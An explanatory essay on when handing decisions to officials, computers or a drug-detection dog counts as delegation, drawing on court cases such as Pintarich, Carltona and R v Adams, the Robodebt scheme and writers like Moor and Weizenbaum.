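# Delegating decisions among humans, computers and animals

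## Deciding, advising and delegating: the basic terms

Delegation means handing over a power to decide. One party could settle a question but leaves it open for another to settle. Ministers delegate to officials, judges to probation officers, and patients to relatives. People also hand over work that looks much like deciding to computers, and occasionally to animals, but they disagree about whether this is also delegation or only the use of an instrument. This dispute is hard to state without agreed terms, most of which can be introduced through the example of a traffic stop.

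### A traffic stop

On June 24, 2006, a police officer named Wheetley pulled over Clayton Harris, a Florida man, because the licence plate on his truck had expired. Harris seemed nervous and disoriented, according to SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the US Supreme Court. Wheetley also saw an open beer can. He asked to search the truck, and Harris refused. Wheetley then led his trained narcotics dog, Aldo, around the truck, and at the driver's door handle Aldo gave an alert, the signal that a drug odour is present. Wheetley searched the truck, treating the alert as probable cause, the degree of suspicion that American law generally requires before police search a car without consent. *Drug Dog Case*, the State of Tennessee's short summary of the litigation that followed, reports that he found nothing Aldo was trained to detect. He did find pseudoephedrine and other ingredients of methamphetamine,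 and he arrested Harris for those.

The decision to search the truck could be attributed to Wheetley, since he could have ignored the dog's alert and written a ticket. The alert also mattered, because without it he had no ground for a search on which he was prepared to act, and all he did to get one was walk the dog around the truck. The decision might also be attributed to the judges who settle what an alert is worth in law, whose rulings a later section covers.

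It is hard to say who decided, partly because several questions were open at the roadside: whether the truck smelled of drugs, whether Wheetley was allowed to search it, and whether he would. We have to specify which question we mean before we can say who decided it.

To make a *decision* is to settle an open question, with consequences for what someone may do or will receive. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a thesis on the authority of digital systems, likewise holds that a decision requires at least two options, even if they are only to act or to refrain. The thesis also counts merely accepting a view as a decision, which the narrower definition here does not. If Wheetley had privately concluded that Harris was hiding something and driven off, he would have formed a belief but settled nothing for Harris.

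*Authority* is a recognised power to settle a question so that others must or may act on the answer. It can rest on formal rules (de jure authority) or on people going along with it (de facto authority), and Weggemans notes that the same person may have both. Wheetley's office gave him de jure authority. A bystander who takes charge after a road accident, and whom everybody obeys, has only de facto authority.

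*Discretion* is room to choose among several permitted answers. After the alert, Wheetley had discretion because he was free to search or not. A *tool*, such as the torch an officer shines into a truck, carries out or informs someone else's decision without deciding anything itself.

### Four conditions

In a delegation, the *giver* is the party whose power to decide changes hands (lawyers and economists say "principal"), and the *delegate* is whoever or whatever receives it. A working test has four conditions:

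1. The giver holds a power to settle some question.
2. The question is still open when the giver hands the power over.
3. What the delegate produces settles the question, or changes what others may do.
4. The giver can set limits to the power and can take it back.

Each condition rules out some cases. Nobody can delegate a power they lack. Someone who carries out a choice that is already complete is only running an errand. An opinion that changes nothing until somebody else acts on it is advice. A king who abdicates has not delegated his throne, because he cannot take it back. Later sections test these conditions on computers and dogs, although the conditions were made for people and do not always fit even human cases well.

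### Judges and their delegates

Courts offer the best human model because litigants often complain that a judge has delegated too much, and other judges must rule on those complaints in writing. *The Judicial Nondelegation Doctrine* (Iuliano, 2023) collects 1,355 such American rulings from 1789 to 2021. In the typical case, a judge lets an offender stay out of prison on probation and leaves a probation officer to set the curfew hours or the number of drug tests. This meets all four conditions: the judge holds the power to punish, the judge has left the details open, the officer's decision binds the offender, and the judge can word the order tightly or change it later.

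Iuliano's definition of a judicial delegation has three parts: the giver holds judicial power under the constitution, the power given is judicial, and the recipient did not already have it. The first part matches the first condition above. If the President told the Justice Department to sentence convicts, the order would fail because the President has no sentencing power to give, not because it was a bad delegation. Under the third part, a judge who passes a case to a colleague of equal rank has delegated nothing by this definition, because the colleague already had the power to hear it.

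To test whether a task carries discretion, Iuliano suggests imagining it given to a hundred different people. If all hundred would reach the same outcome in the same way, the task is "ministerial", closer to a command than to a transfer of authority. Two Florida cases show how fine the line can be. In a 1996 case, a judge imposed a harsher sentence than the guidelines advised, gave the reasons aloud, and had the prosecutor write them up. The appeal court approved. In a 1987 case, the judge imposed a harsher sentence but left the prosecutor to come up with the reasons, and the state's supreme court struck that down. Both prosecutors had some choice of words, but only the one in the 1987 case had to decide why the offender deserved a harsher sentence.

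Whether a court strikes down a judge's delegation seems to depend much more on the power delegated than on who receives it. Courts struck down between 37% and 45% of the delegations in Iuliano's collection whether the recipient was a court officer, a government agency, another judge, a private party or a probation officer. By type of power, the share struck down ranged from 13% for findings of fact to 64% for restitution, meaning the amount and timing of payments. The collection includes only delegations that somebody challenged and a court ruled on, so we can infer little from it about the thousands that go unchallenged every day.

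Limits on delegation matter too, although courts apply them erratically. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected an order for "at least two" drug tests, as directed by the probation officer, because it set no maximum. Two years later the same court accepted an order that allowed up to 104 tests a year. Iuliano finds no coherent principle that could support both rulings. This criticism seems a little harsh, since only the second order protected the offender with a maximum, although a maximum of 104 tests a year is not much protection.

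Iuliano would uphold a delegation only if the judge names a bounded range of outcomes and definite factors for choosing among them. Iuliano argues that the delegate then merely applies the judge's will, but such an order can still leave the delegate something to decide. In Iuliano's example, a judge lets a mother visit her child weekly as long as she makes "successful progress" in a treatment programme. A social worker has to judge whether her progress is successful, and the visits depend on that judgment, so by the four conditions the order still delegates a decision, though a narrow one.

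### Patients and proxies

Healthcare proxies are a hard case for this test. The dissertation *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making* describes them as people who make ethical decisions on behalf of those who cannot. Suppose a patient names her sister. The patient has the power to accept or refuse treatment, her future treatment is undecided, and her sister's answer will settle it. Taking the power back is harder. The patient can write limits into the document and revoke it while her mind is clear, but her sister's power starts to matter just when the patient can no longer do so. Either control in advance is enough for the fourth condition, or someone else, such as a court, must be able to revoke the power for her. If the patient named nobody and the law picks the sister, the sister's power comes from the law and the patient has delegated nothing.

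### Passing the power on

A delegate may not ordinarily hand its power to somebody else. Lawyers state this rule against *sub-delegation* in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate cannot delegate"). The rule exists because a giver chooses a delegate for its judgement, or because it answers to the giver, and sub-delegation leaves the power with someone the giver never chose.

Government could not function if the rule applied strictly to ministers. During the Second World War, British regulations allowed the Commissioners of Works, headed by a minister, to requisition property. When an official in the ministry requisitioned a factory, its owners, Carltona Ltd, went to court. According to the case note *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, they argued that the minister's power was itself delegated, so he could not delegate it again. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument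 in 1943. Lord Greene wrote that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". The official's act therefore counts as the minister's own, a rule lawyers now call the Carltona principle.

Strictly speaking, this is not delegation in law. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that the minister acts through the official, so the legal requirements for delegating a power, including that the giver keep close control, do not apply. The arrangement still meets the four conditions for delegation, because the official settles a question that the minister left open, and the minister can narrow or withdraw the permission. These conclusions are compatible because the four conditions concern who settled the question, while the Carltona principle determines whose act it is in law.

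The leading case on the principle's limits depends on the difference between signing an order and deciding to make it. In July 1973 the British authorities interned (detained without trial) Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. The law allowed such an order "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that a person was suspected of involvement in terrorism, and a separate paragraph let junior ministers sign it. A junior minister signed Adams's order, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had ever considered the case. Adams tried twice to escape and was imprisoned for it. He appealed decades later, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed his convictions in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020).

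Lord Kerr relied on the wording, which distinguished making an order from signing it, and on the gravity of a power to detain someone without trial, perhaps indefinitely. He also considered whether personal decisions would have been practicable. They would have been, since Merlyn Rees, Secretary of State from March 1974, considered every order himself. Kerr contrasted this with an earlier case in which the courts let junior ministers set the minimum terms of life prisoners, when 274 such cases came up in one year. He doubted, without finally ruling on it, that the law presumes the Carltona principle to apply. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* suggests that officials who had relied on such a presumption may need to reconsider.

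The government wants to undo the ruling. In his statement *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill*, Benn (2025), the current Secretary of State, describes the order as unlawful because Whitelaw had not personally signed it. This is slightly inaccurate, because the court held that others could sign the order but that Whitelaw had to make the judgement about Adams himself. Benn also argues that Whitelaw would without real doubt have reached the same decision on the same material. That may be true, but the court's ruling concerned who had to make the decision. Two clauses of the bill would treat junior ministers' orders as having always been the Secretary of State's own. Ministers were still defending these clauses in the House of Lords in May 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The bill is not yet law, but it has passed its second reading there, according to The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation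 passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026).

### Advice, deference and abandonment

An adviser proposes an answer, and the person with the power to decide remains free to reject it. American constitutional law gives this distinction great weight. The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private company to help set what telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service. Challengers argued that this arrangement gave public power to a private company. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in June 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the agency had kept all the decision-making authority and the company gave only non-binding advice. Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025) notes that the majority also called the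 company "broadly subordinate" to the agency.

Deference goes further than taking advice, because someone who defers to an expert adopts the expert's answer without checking it. Weggemans, following the theorist Friedman, calls this a surrender of private judgement, meaning that the person does not make compliance depend on examining the matter for themselves. A patient who accepts a surgeon's recommendation in this way has deferred to the surgeon but has not delegated the decision, since the surgeon still needs her consent to operate.

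Deference and careful agreement can look the same to an observer. Iuliano describes an Illinois judge who asked the prosecutor to recommend a sentence and then imposed it. The Illinois Supreme Court approved this in 1972 because the judge had enough facts to reach an independent view. Two years later, the California Supreme Court called a similar practice "willful misconduct".

Abandonment is different because the giver stops attending to the question. In a Mississippi murder trial in the 1890s, the judge left to visit a sick friend and appointed a local lawyer to run the trial in his absence. The appeal court rejected this arrangement. In a more recent case, a Nebraska court let a father decide, without any guidance, whether his child's mother could visit. The state's supreme court upheld the order in 2006 because the mother could always ask the court to change it. Formally, that satisfies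 the fourth condition. Iuliano objects that most people never seek such a review, and cites a finding that 86% of low-income Americans with substantial legal problems went without basic legal help.

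## Whether a computer can make a decision

People disagree about whether a computer can decide anything at all, whereas with a probation officer or a junior minister they disagree only about whether that person had the power to make the decision. If a computer cannot decide, nobody can delegate a decision to one, and every program is a tool, however much depends on its output.

### A program that plays checkers

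In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor separates two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense it means only selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card in a card trick. In the broad sense it means finding the options, weighing them, and selecting one on that basis. A sceptic might grant that computers decide in the narrow sense, much as a tossed coin does, but deny that they ever decide in the broad one.

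Moor's counterexample is a checkers program by the computer scientist A. L. Samuel. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves and take 10²¹ centuries. The program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a polynomial, a formula in which each term stood for some arrangement of pieces and squares. It played many games, some against itself, and used them to adjust the weight of each term and to try new terms from a stockpile. It played poorly at first but eventually beat a champion. Moor calls this a paradigm of decision making. If a person scored positions with the same polynomial, only more slowly, we would still call that deciding.

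Moor thinks a decision need not be conscious, since drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. Moor also rejects the idea that only the people who use a computer decide, because that idea confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many Americans have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one has the power, which comes from an election. The voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. The difference between ability and power matters for delegation because whoever delegates a decision can hand over the power to make it but not the ability.

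One objection is that the program evaluates moves only under our description of it. Moor admits in a note that a computer is, on one level, just a physical system, and that we have to interpret its activity even to say that it does arithmetic. Margaryan (2025) goes further in *AI is not an agent*, replying to the writer Yuval Harari's claim that AI can make decisions by itself. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and reflects on what it does, and that AI is a tool because current machines do none of this. That may be right about agency, but it does not follow that the machine settles nothing, since the opponents of Samuel's program had to respond to its moves even if it had no intentions.

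Calling a computer a decision maker can also mislead. In Moor's example, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which 20% of the staff have the least seniority. The company decided how many people to lay off and by what criterion.

### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, drew a different distinction, between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he saw deciding as a computational activity that someone can eventually program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which takes in emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

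Weizenbaum accepted that computers can decide. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him as writing that they "can make judicial decisions", but he thought that nobody should give them the job. They might reach correct answers, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence would stay alien to ours in some human affairs, because it gets its knowledge from a different experience of the world.

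Moor replies that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than any of its members, and a computer that never has an infection may be good at deciding how to treat one. It is also unclear what Weizenbaum meant by "bases", which could be the computer's internal workings or the justifications it could offer. Weizenbaum did not show that either must be unacceptable. A computer could conceivably support a ruling with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

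This is a good reply about competence, but that was only part of Weizenbaum's worry. McCarthy, another computer scientist, had asked what could be wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a machine's patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects. Giving the machine more information doesn't answer that objection. The objection is a reason to keep certain decisions from computers, but it doesn't settle whether computers can make them.

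### Original and derivative decisions

*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023) classifies decisions by how much earlier decisions determine them. Original decisions require independent and often creative thinking, while derivative decisions implement original ones. For example, the body that writes the rules of a sport makes original decisions, and the referee who applies them makes derivative ones. Similarly, a university makes original decisions when it sets admissions criteria, and tutors make derivative ones when they apply those criteria.

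Alrawashdeh would let computers make derivative decisions but reserve original ones for moral agents, whom we can properly blame or praise. To be a moral agent, a computer would have to grasp moral reasons, and on this view it could not do so without being conscious and feeling pain and pleasure. Both that premise and the line between the two kinds of decision are open to dispute.

Moor proposes a similar but much narrower restriction, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values. If a university fixed its aims and let a program write the admissions criteria, it would break Alrawashdeh's rule but probably not Moor's. Within our basic goals, Moor would use results to judge whether a computer should decide. He would even stop people from overriding computer-driven cars if the accident rate soared whenever they did.

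Alrawashdeh admits that the line is often blurry and gives the essay itself as an example. Its argument was original, but competition rules set its question and length. The social worker who had to judge a mother's "successful progress" was in a similar position. Programs that learn are even harder to place. Samuel's program got its rules and aim from people but set its own weights by playing, so people had only partly decided the standard by which it chose moves. This seems the most serious difficulty for the distinction, because developers now train many systems instead of writing out their rules.

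### The letter to Mr Pintarich

Courts must settle whether somebody has made a decision when money depends on it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a man who owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountants asked the tax office to waive all the interest. Mr Celantano, the official who handled the request, spoke to Pintarich and then typed some details into a template on his computer. The system generated a letter and sent it from another place without Celantano reading it first.

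The letter was unsigned but carried the name of the Deputy Commissioner. It read "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" and described this figure as including interest. The sum was about $17,000 more than the tax alone. Pintarich borrowed from his bank because of the letter and paid on time. In May 2016 the tax office waived only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already agreed to waive nearly all of it and could not decide again. Celantano testified that he had decided nothing about the interest and could not explain how the sentence about it had got into the letter. He had also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

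Pintarich lost by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with him that the letter naturally read as an offer to settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest has two elements, "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and "an objective manifestation of that conclusion". The letter was the manifestation, but neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest. The judges took these elements from an earlier refugee case, in which a tribunal member had clearly made up his mind and the only question was whether he had made the result final. They accepted that their ruling might seem unfair to Pintarich, but thought such cases would probably be rare.

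Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the usual expectation of a mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He asked whether the official's conduct was normal practice for the agency, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. By that standard Celantano's letter was a decision, though a tax demand from a dog catcher would not be. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates and then signs without checking, missing a mistake in it. He also relied on a case about two organisers who wanted to hold beach polo tournaments at the same place and time. The court in that case held that the local council, by giving one of them a permit, had also refused the other, whether or not anybody had thought about the refusal.

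Kerr's test seems the better one for automated decisions. If every decision needed both of the majority's elements, a system that ran without an official's attention could never make one, and an agency could disown its own letters by showing that nobody had thought about them. The majority accepted that their general statement might not fit every issue, so they did not go that far. The computer in this case also did far less than Samuel's program. It only filled in a template, so the case is better authority on officials' mistakes than on whether computers can decide.

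The ruling still worries administrative lawyers. *Deliberation and automation*, a journal article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision". According to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, the ruling lets the tax office argue in other cases that an automated letter had no mental process behind it. The title of another article, *‘It is a bad look’*, quotes a senior tax official describing the refusal to waive the interest.

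### Statutes that settle the point

A legislature can settle whether a computer can make a decision, so that the courts need not. Section 2 of the United Kingdom's *Social Security Act 1998* allows the Secretary of State's decisions on many benefits to be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", wording that treats the computer as making the decision.

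According to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, Australia's Parliament added section 495A to the Migration Act in 2001. The section lets the minister use computer programs, under the minister's control, for any decision that migration law allows or requires the minister to make. It treats the program's decision as the minister's own, much as the Carltona principle treats an official's act. AustLII's *National Health Act 1953* (1953) contains a similar rule for administrative action under part of that Act. Migration Alliance's *DIBP administrative decisions by computer* (2014) is critical of section 495A, which it reprints under the words "Welcome to Stasiland".

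People can apply these rules without knowing whether a program thinks. Section 495A would work even if Margaryan were right that the program is only a tool, because the decision belongs to the minister either way. In practice, the Australian immigration department treats grants and refusals differently, though the section's general wording does not. The department told The Koala News, for *Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*, that its computer-assisted processes extend to granting student visas, but that a human officer makes every decision to refuse one.

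Counsel's *Good decision making*, an article on automation in British welfare benefits, warns that even when a statute permits an agency to automate decisions, a court might still find an unlawful delegation of authority if no human decision-maker oversees the system.

### Three test cases

When Samuel's program moves a piece, it decides in Moor's broad sense. In Weizenbaum's terms it decides without choosing, and in Alrawashdeh's terms the move is mostly derivative. The rules of checkers are closer to Kerr's view in Pintarich's case than to the majority's test, because a legal move counts whatever the player was thinking, though that test was not made for board games. A computer can also make decisions that nobody delegated to it. When the program played against itself, it decided every move, but nobody had given up a turn. If Samuel had played a champion and let the program pick his moves,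 he would have delegated them.

A computer may do much less to assess tax than to choose a checkers move. Justice Perry notes in the Federal Court of Australia's *iDecide* that computer systems are used whenever somebody lodges a tax return online. Suppose one of them multiplies the declared income by the legal rates. It compares no alternatives, so it does not decide in Moor's broad sense, and Weizenbaum and Alrawashdeh would have no reason to object to it. But the taxpayer has to pay the amount it calculates. On a literal reading of the majority's two elements, this would not be a decision unless a statute treated it as one. Kerr would call it a decision because it is normal practice and looks like one to everybody. Waiving interest is different because one ground for it in Australian law is that it would be "fair and reasonable", and a program applying that test would have to weigh people's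 circumstances.

For the third case, suppose a shop lets a language model approve refunds of up to $100 for any reasonable complaint. A customer writes that a kettle arrived dented, the model approves $40, and the payment system sends the money. Moor would probably call this a decision under fuzzy standards, where answers are hard to classify as right or wrong and we have to judge competence partly by the reasons given. Moor's own example is MYCIN, a medical program that recommended drugs for infections. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable, and it could explain each one using the rules that had produced it. Examining the reasons is a weaker check on a language model, which can write equally plausible reasons for approving the refund and for refusing it.

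Weizenbaum might say that it takes judgement to tell whether a complaint is reasonable, although his concern was with courts and psychiatry. On Alrawashdeh's account, the refund is derivative if the shop's policy covers the case, and closer to original if the model has only the word "reasonable" to guide it. The customer received the $40, but if the majority's test applied to shops, there was no decision, because no employee reached a conclusion about the kettle, whereas Kerr's test would count the refund as a decision.

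### Minds and effects

The dispute over whether a program evaluates, chooses or understands moral reasons is about minds. It is separate from disputes about legal effect, such as whether the customer may keep the refund or the tax office may demand more interest. The majority in Pintarich's case made a mental process a condition of legal effect. Under the British and Australian statutes, a computer's output can have legal effect without one.

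Delegation requires only that the delegate's output have the effect of a decision. Under the four-condition test, the output must settle the question or change what others may do, and the model's approval does this. If delegation also required a mind, a shop that left every refund to the model would have delegated nothing, even though its staff had settled none of the claims. We would then need another word for what the shop had done, and would still have to ask the same questions about its limits and how to withdraw it.

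Minds still matter to whether somebody may or should delegate a decision. The order against Gerry Adams failed because the law required the Secretary of State's own judgement. Weizenbaum's and Alrawashdeh's objections are also reasons not to delegate certain decisions, and they would have little point if delegating those decisions were impossible.

The coin toss is awkward for this view. Two captains who toss a coin to see who bats first also let something else settle an open question, but it seems odd to call the coin their delegate. Perhaps this is because how the coin lands does not depend on the details of the case, whereas Samuel's program responds to the board and the refund model responds to the complaint. Anyone who wants to exclude coins can require a delegate to respond to such details. They can test the refund model by changing the complaint and seeing whether the answer changes,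 without deciding whether the model is conscious.

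## Why many uses of computers delegate nothing

A payroll program responds to the details of each case, paying an employee more if she works more hours. That distinguishes it from a coin, but doesn't make it a delegate. It fails the second of the four conditions because the employer and employee have agreed on an hourly wage before it runs, which leaves it nothing to decide.

### Storing, sending and calculating

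A computer that stores a file or sends a message decides nothing. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur describes a rule that puts a certain report into a certain email whenever the report comes in. An employee doing the same job would have only one correct option, so automating it takes no choice away from anyone. A birthday reminder in a calendar is similar, because the user has already decided to send a friend good wishes and the calendar only reminds them of the date.

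Calculation is a slightly harder case because nobody knows the answer in advance. Canada's income tax law of 1917 contained a formula, and taxpayers could not know what they owed until somebody did the sum. But that did not make the question open. A question is open if whoever answers it may choose among answers, and a calculator that chose its answer would be broken. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (McCann, 2023) points out that the same law let the minister set a "reasonable allowance" for depreciation. The size of that allowance was an open question, which arithmetic alone could not settle.

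### Complete rules

McCann's clearest example of a complete rule is the dog licence in Vancouver. The city issues one to any owner who supplies the required details and pays the fee. A program can issue the licence, and its output has a legal effect for the owner, so the program meets the third condition. But it fails the second, because the city decided every case when it adopted the rule. McCann writes that at this end of the spectrum there is "in effect no decision-making at all".

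Vancouver also has muzzle and security requirements for aggressive dogs, meaning those with a known tendency to attack without provocation. Somebody has to judge whether a dog that bit a postman was provoked, and a program that made this judgment would be settling an open question.

Iuliano's test of a hundred people is useful here if we apply it to the giver's instruction rather than to the code. A program with fixed settings, even Samuel's checkers player once it has finished learning, would give the same answer on a hundred machines, so testing the code would suggest that computers never have anything left to decide. But a hundred people told to issue a licence whenever the form and fee arrive would all do the same thing, while a hundred people told to find a good move in checkers would not all choose the same one. Samuel had given his program a way of looking for moves, but nobody had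 decided which move it should make.

Christopher Miller, an engineer who designs ways for people to direct drones, makes a similar distinction in *Trust and Delegation* (2014). He describes delegation as instruction that leaves some decisions to the subordinate. His example is the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws to one of them. The person calling the play leaves others to decide who runs where and who gets the ball. As instructions become more complete, they leave fewer decisions to the subordinate, until "instruction becomes programming" and the person giving them has to foresee every contingency.

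*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) sets out seven levels of authority, from full to none, and does not count a task handed over with no authority as delegated. At two of the levels above "none", the subordinate can only recommend a plan or criticise the supervisor's. Miller counts these as delegation, but under the four conditions they are advice.

A complete rule can have an unpredictable result. McCann puts British Columbia's moose lottery in the same class as the tax formula, but a hundred draws would produce a hundred different sets of winners, so the hundred-person test gives the wrong answer here. The lottery is like the captains' coin, because people decided to choose at random and the draw takes no account of who the applicants are.

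### Five ordinary systems

A woman sets her home thermostat to 20 degrees. She has the power to heat the house and can change the setting at any time, so the first and fourth conditions hold. The second does not, because in choosing 20 degrees she also settled what the thermostat should do at 19. If she buys a model that learns her habits and picks the temperature itself, she leaves open how warm the house should be and so delegates a decision, though a minor one.

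A payroll program multiplies hours by a rate. If an employee clocks in seven minutes late and her contract doesn't cover this, the program has to round her hours somehow, and whoever wrote the rounding rule made a small decision about her wages. The employer may have delegated that decision to the programmer, but neither of them delegated it to the program.

Whether a user delegates a decision to a spam filter depends on the instruction. A user who blocks one address has given the filter a complete rule. A user who tells it to keep out junk has not, because people disagree about whether newsletters and invitations from distant acquaintances are junk. If the filter deletes what it catches, it meets all four conditions, but if it moves messages to a folder that the user reads every evening, it is closer to an adviser.

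A navigation app's route can be advice in one setting and a delegated decision in another. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller distinguishes giving a subordinate a goal, to reach by any available means, from giving it a plan to follow. A driver who enters a destination gives the app a goal. While she is at the wheel, the route is advice, since she can turn off wherever she likes. If a self-driving car follows the route without asking her, the app decides which way she goes. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) observes that most of us let Google Maps choose a route but may not be ready to let the car choose where we are going. That would be a much larger delegation, because the driver would be handing over the goal as well.

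A credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. The score is advice if a loan officer reads it with the rest of the file and makes up her own mind. If the bank's system automatically refuses everyone who scores below 620, the bank has chosen the cut-off, but the model determines which applicants fall below it, and nobody at the bank judges whether a particular applicant will repay. A rule refusing anyone who went bankrupt in the past six years is different, because the bank has already decided what happens to applicants with that record and the computer only checks for it.

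### Work divided at the design stage

Engineers divide work between people and machines long before anyone uses the system. In *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) contrast this fixed automation with delegation between people, which happens during the work and can change as it goes on. They designed a system for planning drone missions in which the operator and the machine share a model that divides large tasks into smaller ones. The operator can hand over tasks at any level, much as a coach calls a play.

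Some automation also adjusts itself. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment in which people supervised a drone and a ground robot while watching a map for changes. In one version, software took over identifying the drone's targets if a person was noticing fewer than half the changes on the map. People noticed more changes in this version than when the software helped regardless of how they were doing, and they noticed the fewest when they did everything by hand.

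The people in that experiment delegated nothing, because the software stepped in according to a rule the researchers had set. In what the paper calls an "adaptable" system, by contrast, the operator chooses what to automate. The paper compares her to a supervisor giving tasks to a team. The operator has more control in such a system but also more work, since deciding what to hand over takes attention.

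The difference between design and use matters for the first and fourth conditions. A soldier whose software already identifies targets never had that job to give away, and may be unable to take it back. But the army that bought the system could have left the job to soldiers, so the army may have delegated it. In the same way, a new employee in an office where a clerk sorts the post has not delegated the sorting, although the office has. The distinction therefore helps identify the giver, but it does not by itself show that nobody delegated.

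### The view that machines only make delegated decisions

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, doubts that a machine could make a decision that nobody delegated. When Conn asked him about the principle that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, Greene found it unclear what would violate it. He asked what decision an AI could make that was "not in some sense delegated to the system by a human", since humans create AI.

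In one sense this is right, since people build the machines and switch them on. But in that sense an employer has delegated everything its staff do, including theft. Greene then suggests a narrower and more useful principle, that people should have decided which decisions the machines will make. The person controlling a walking robot doesn't choose where each foot lands, but has accepted that the robot will. This version of the principle can be violated, because a machine can settle questions that nobody considered giving it.

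Greene worries that it is hard to delegate one thing to a flexible machine without delegating everything, unless the machine shares the assumptions people leave unstated. An employee told to solve a problem, for example, knows without instructions not to murder anyone or spend all the company's money on it. Miller makes a similar point about football, where rule writers generally don't bother to ban guns.

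Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, take the wide view, defining automated decision-making as a human's delegation of a subordinate task, whether of thinking or of deciding, to a machine. They also doubt that any decision is fully automated, because some responsible human always controls the automation. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, use the word "delegation" about as broadly, for machines that pick groceries or make banking choices.

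The wide definition suits Loi and Spielkamp's purpose, which is to make sure that somebody answers for what a public body's software does. People should answer for a faulty payroll program too. But under this definition the payroll program and the credit model are both delegates, so we would need another term for the difference between them. It is probably better to keep "delegation" for the credit model and say that people are responsible for both.

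### Choices made in code

A more serious objection is that a programmer may have had to complete the rule before the computer could apply it. Statutes contain gaps and vague words, but code has to produce some result in every case. Citron argues in *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 law article, that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code. Even if they don't intend to, they make new rules that the public can neither see nor debate.

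Colorado's benefits system is the main example. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the system made decisions using more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public consultation American agencies normally hold. The system ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid cover because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. It denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which was against Colorado law. It also required staff to ask applicants whether they were beggars.

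Citron's article describes programmers as lacking "properly delegated authority", while the abstract of a talk by Citron describes them as "delegated vast and effectively unreviewable discretion". Both can be true, since programmers may have authority in practice without having it in law. But they exercise discretion only when there is something to decide. Colorado's law on drug convictions was settled, so the programmers who got it wrong made a mistake and exercised no discretion. Where a statute is vague, somebody has to choose a meaning. An agency that leaves this choice to a contractor has delegated it, and since the agency's own power came from the legislature, this looks like sub-delegation.

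Programmers can also influence policy before they write any code. Citron reports that information technology specialists in Massachusetts dissuaded officials from adopting benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, widely known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. A person's benefit depended on her income each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what she had earned over a longer period. The software compared those records with what she had reported. If they differed and she did not explain why, it could spread the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights and calculate a debt from the average.

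Suppose a student earned $26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits and earned nothing. Dividing her income for the year by 26 gives $1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have concealed $1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits, although she reported everything correctly.

The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and indicated that the law did not need to change. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the government's wrongful claims at about $1.76 billion, from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million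 of this.

Officials decided who owed money when they adopted the formula, although the scheme's name suggests that a robot did. They chose to accept an average as evidence of what someone earned. A hundred clerks given the same records and told to average the income would have calculated the same debts, only more slowly. The student may have thought it was still undecided whether she owed anything, but officials had already settled that for everyone in her position. The scheme also fails the first condition, because the law gave nobody the power to raise debts on this basis, so there was no such power to delegate.

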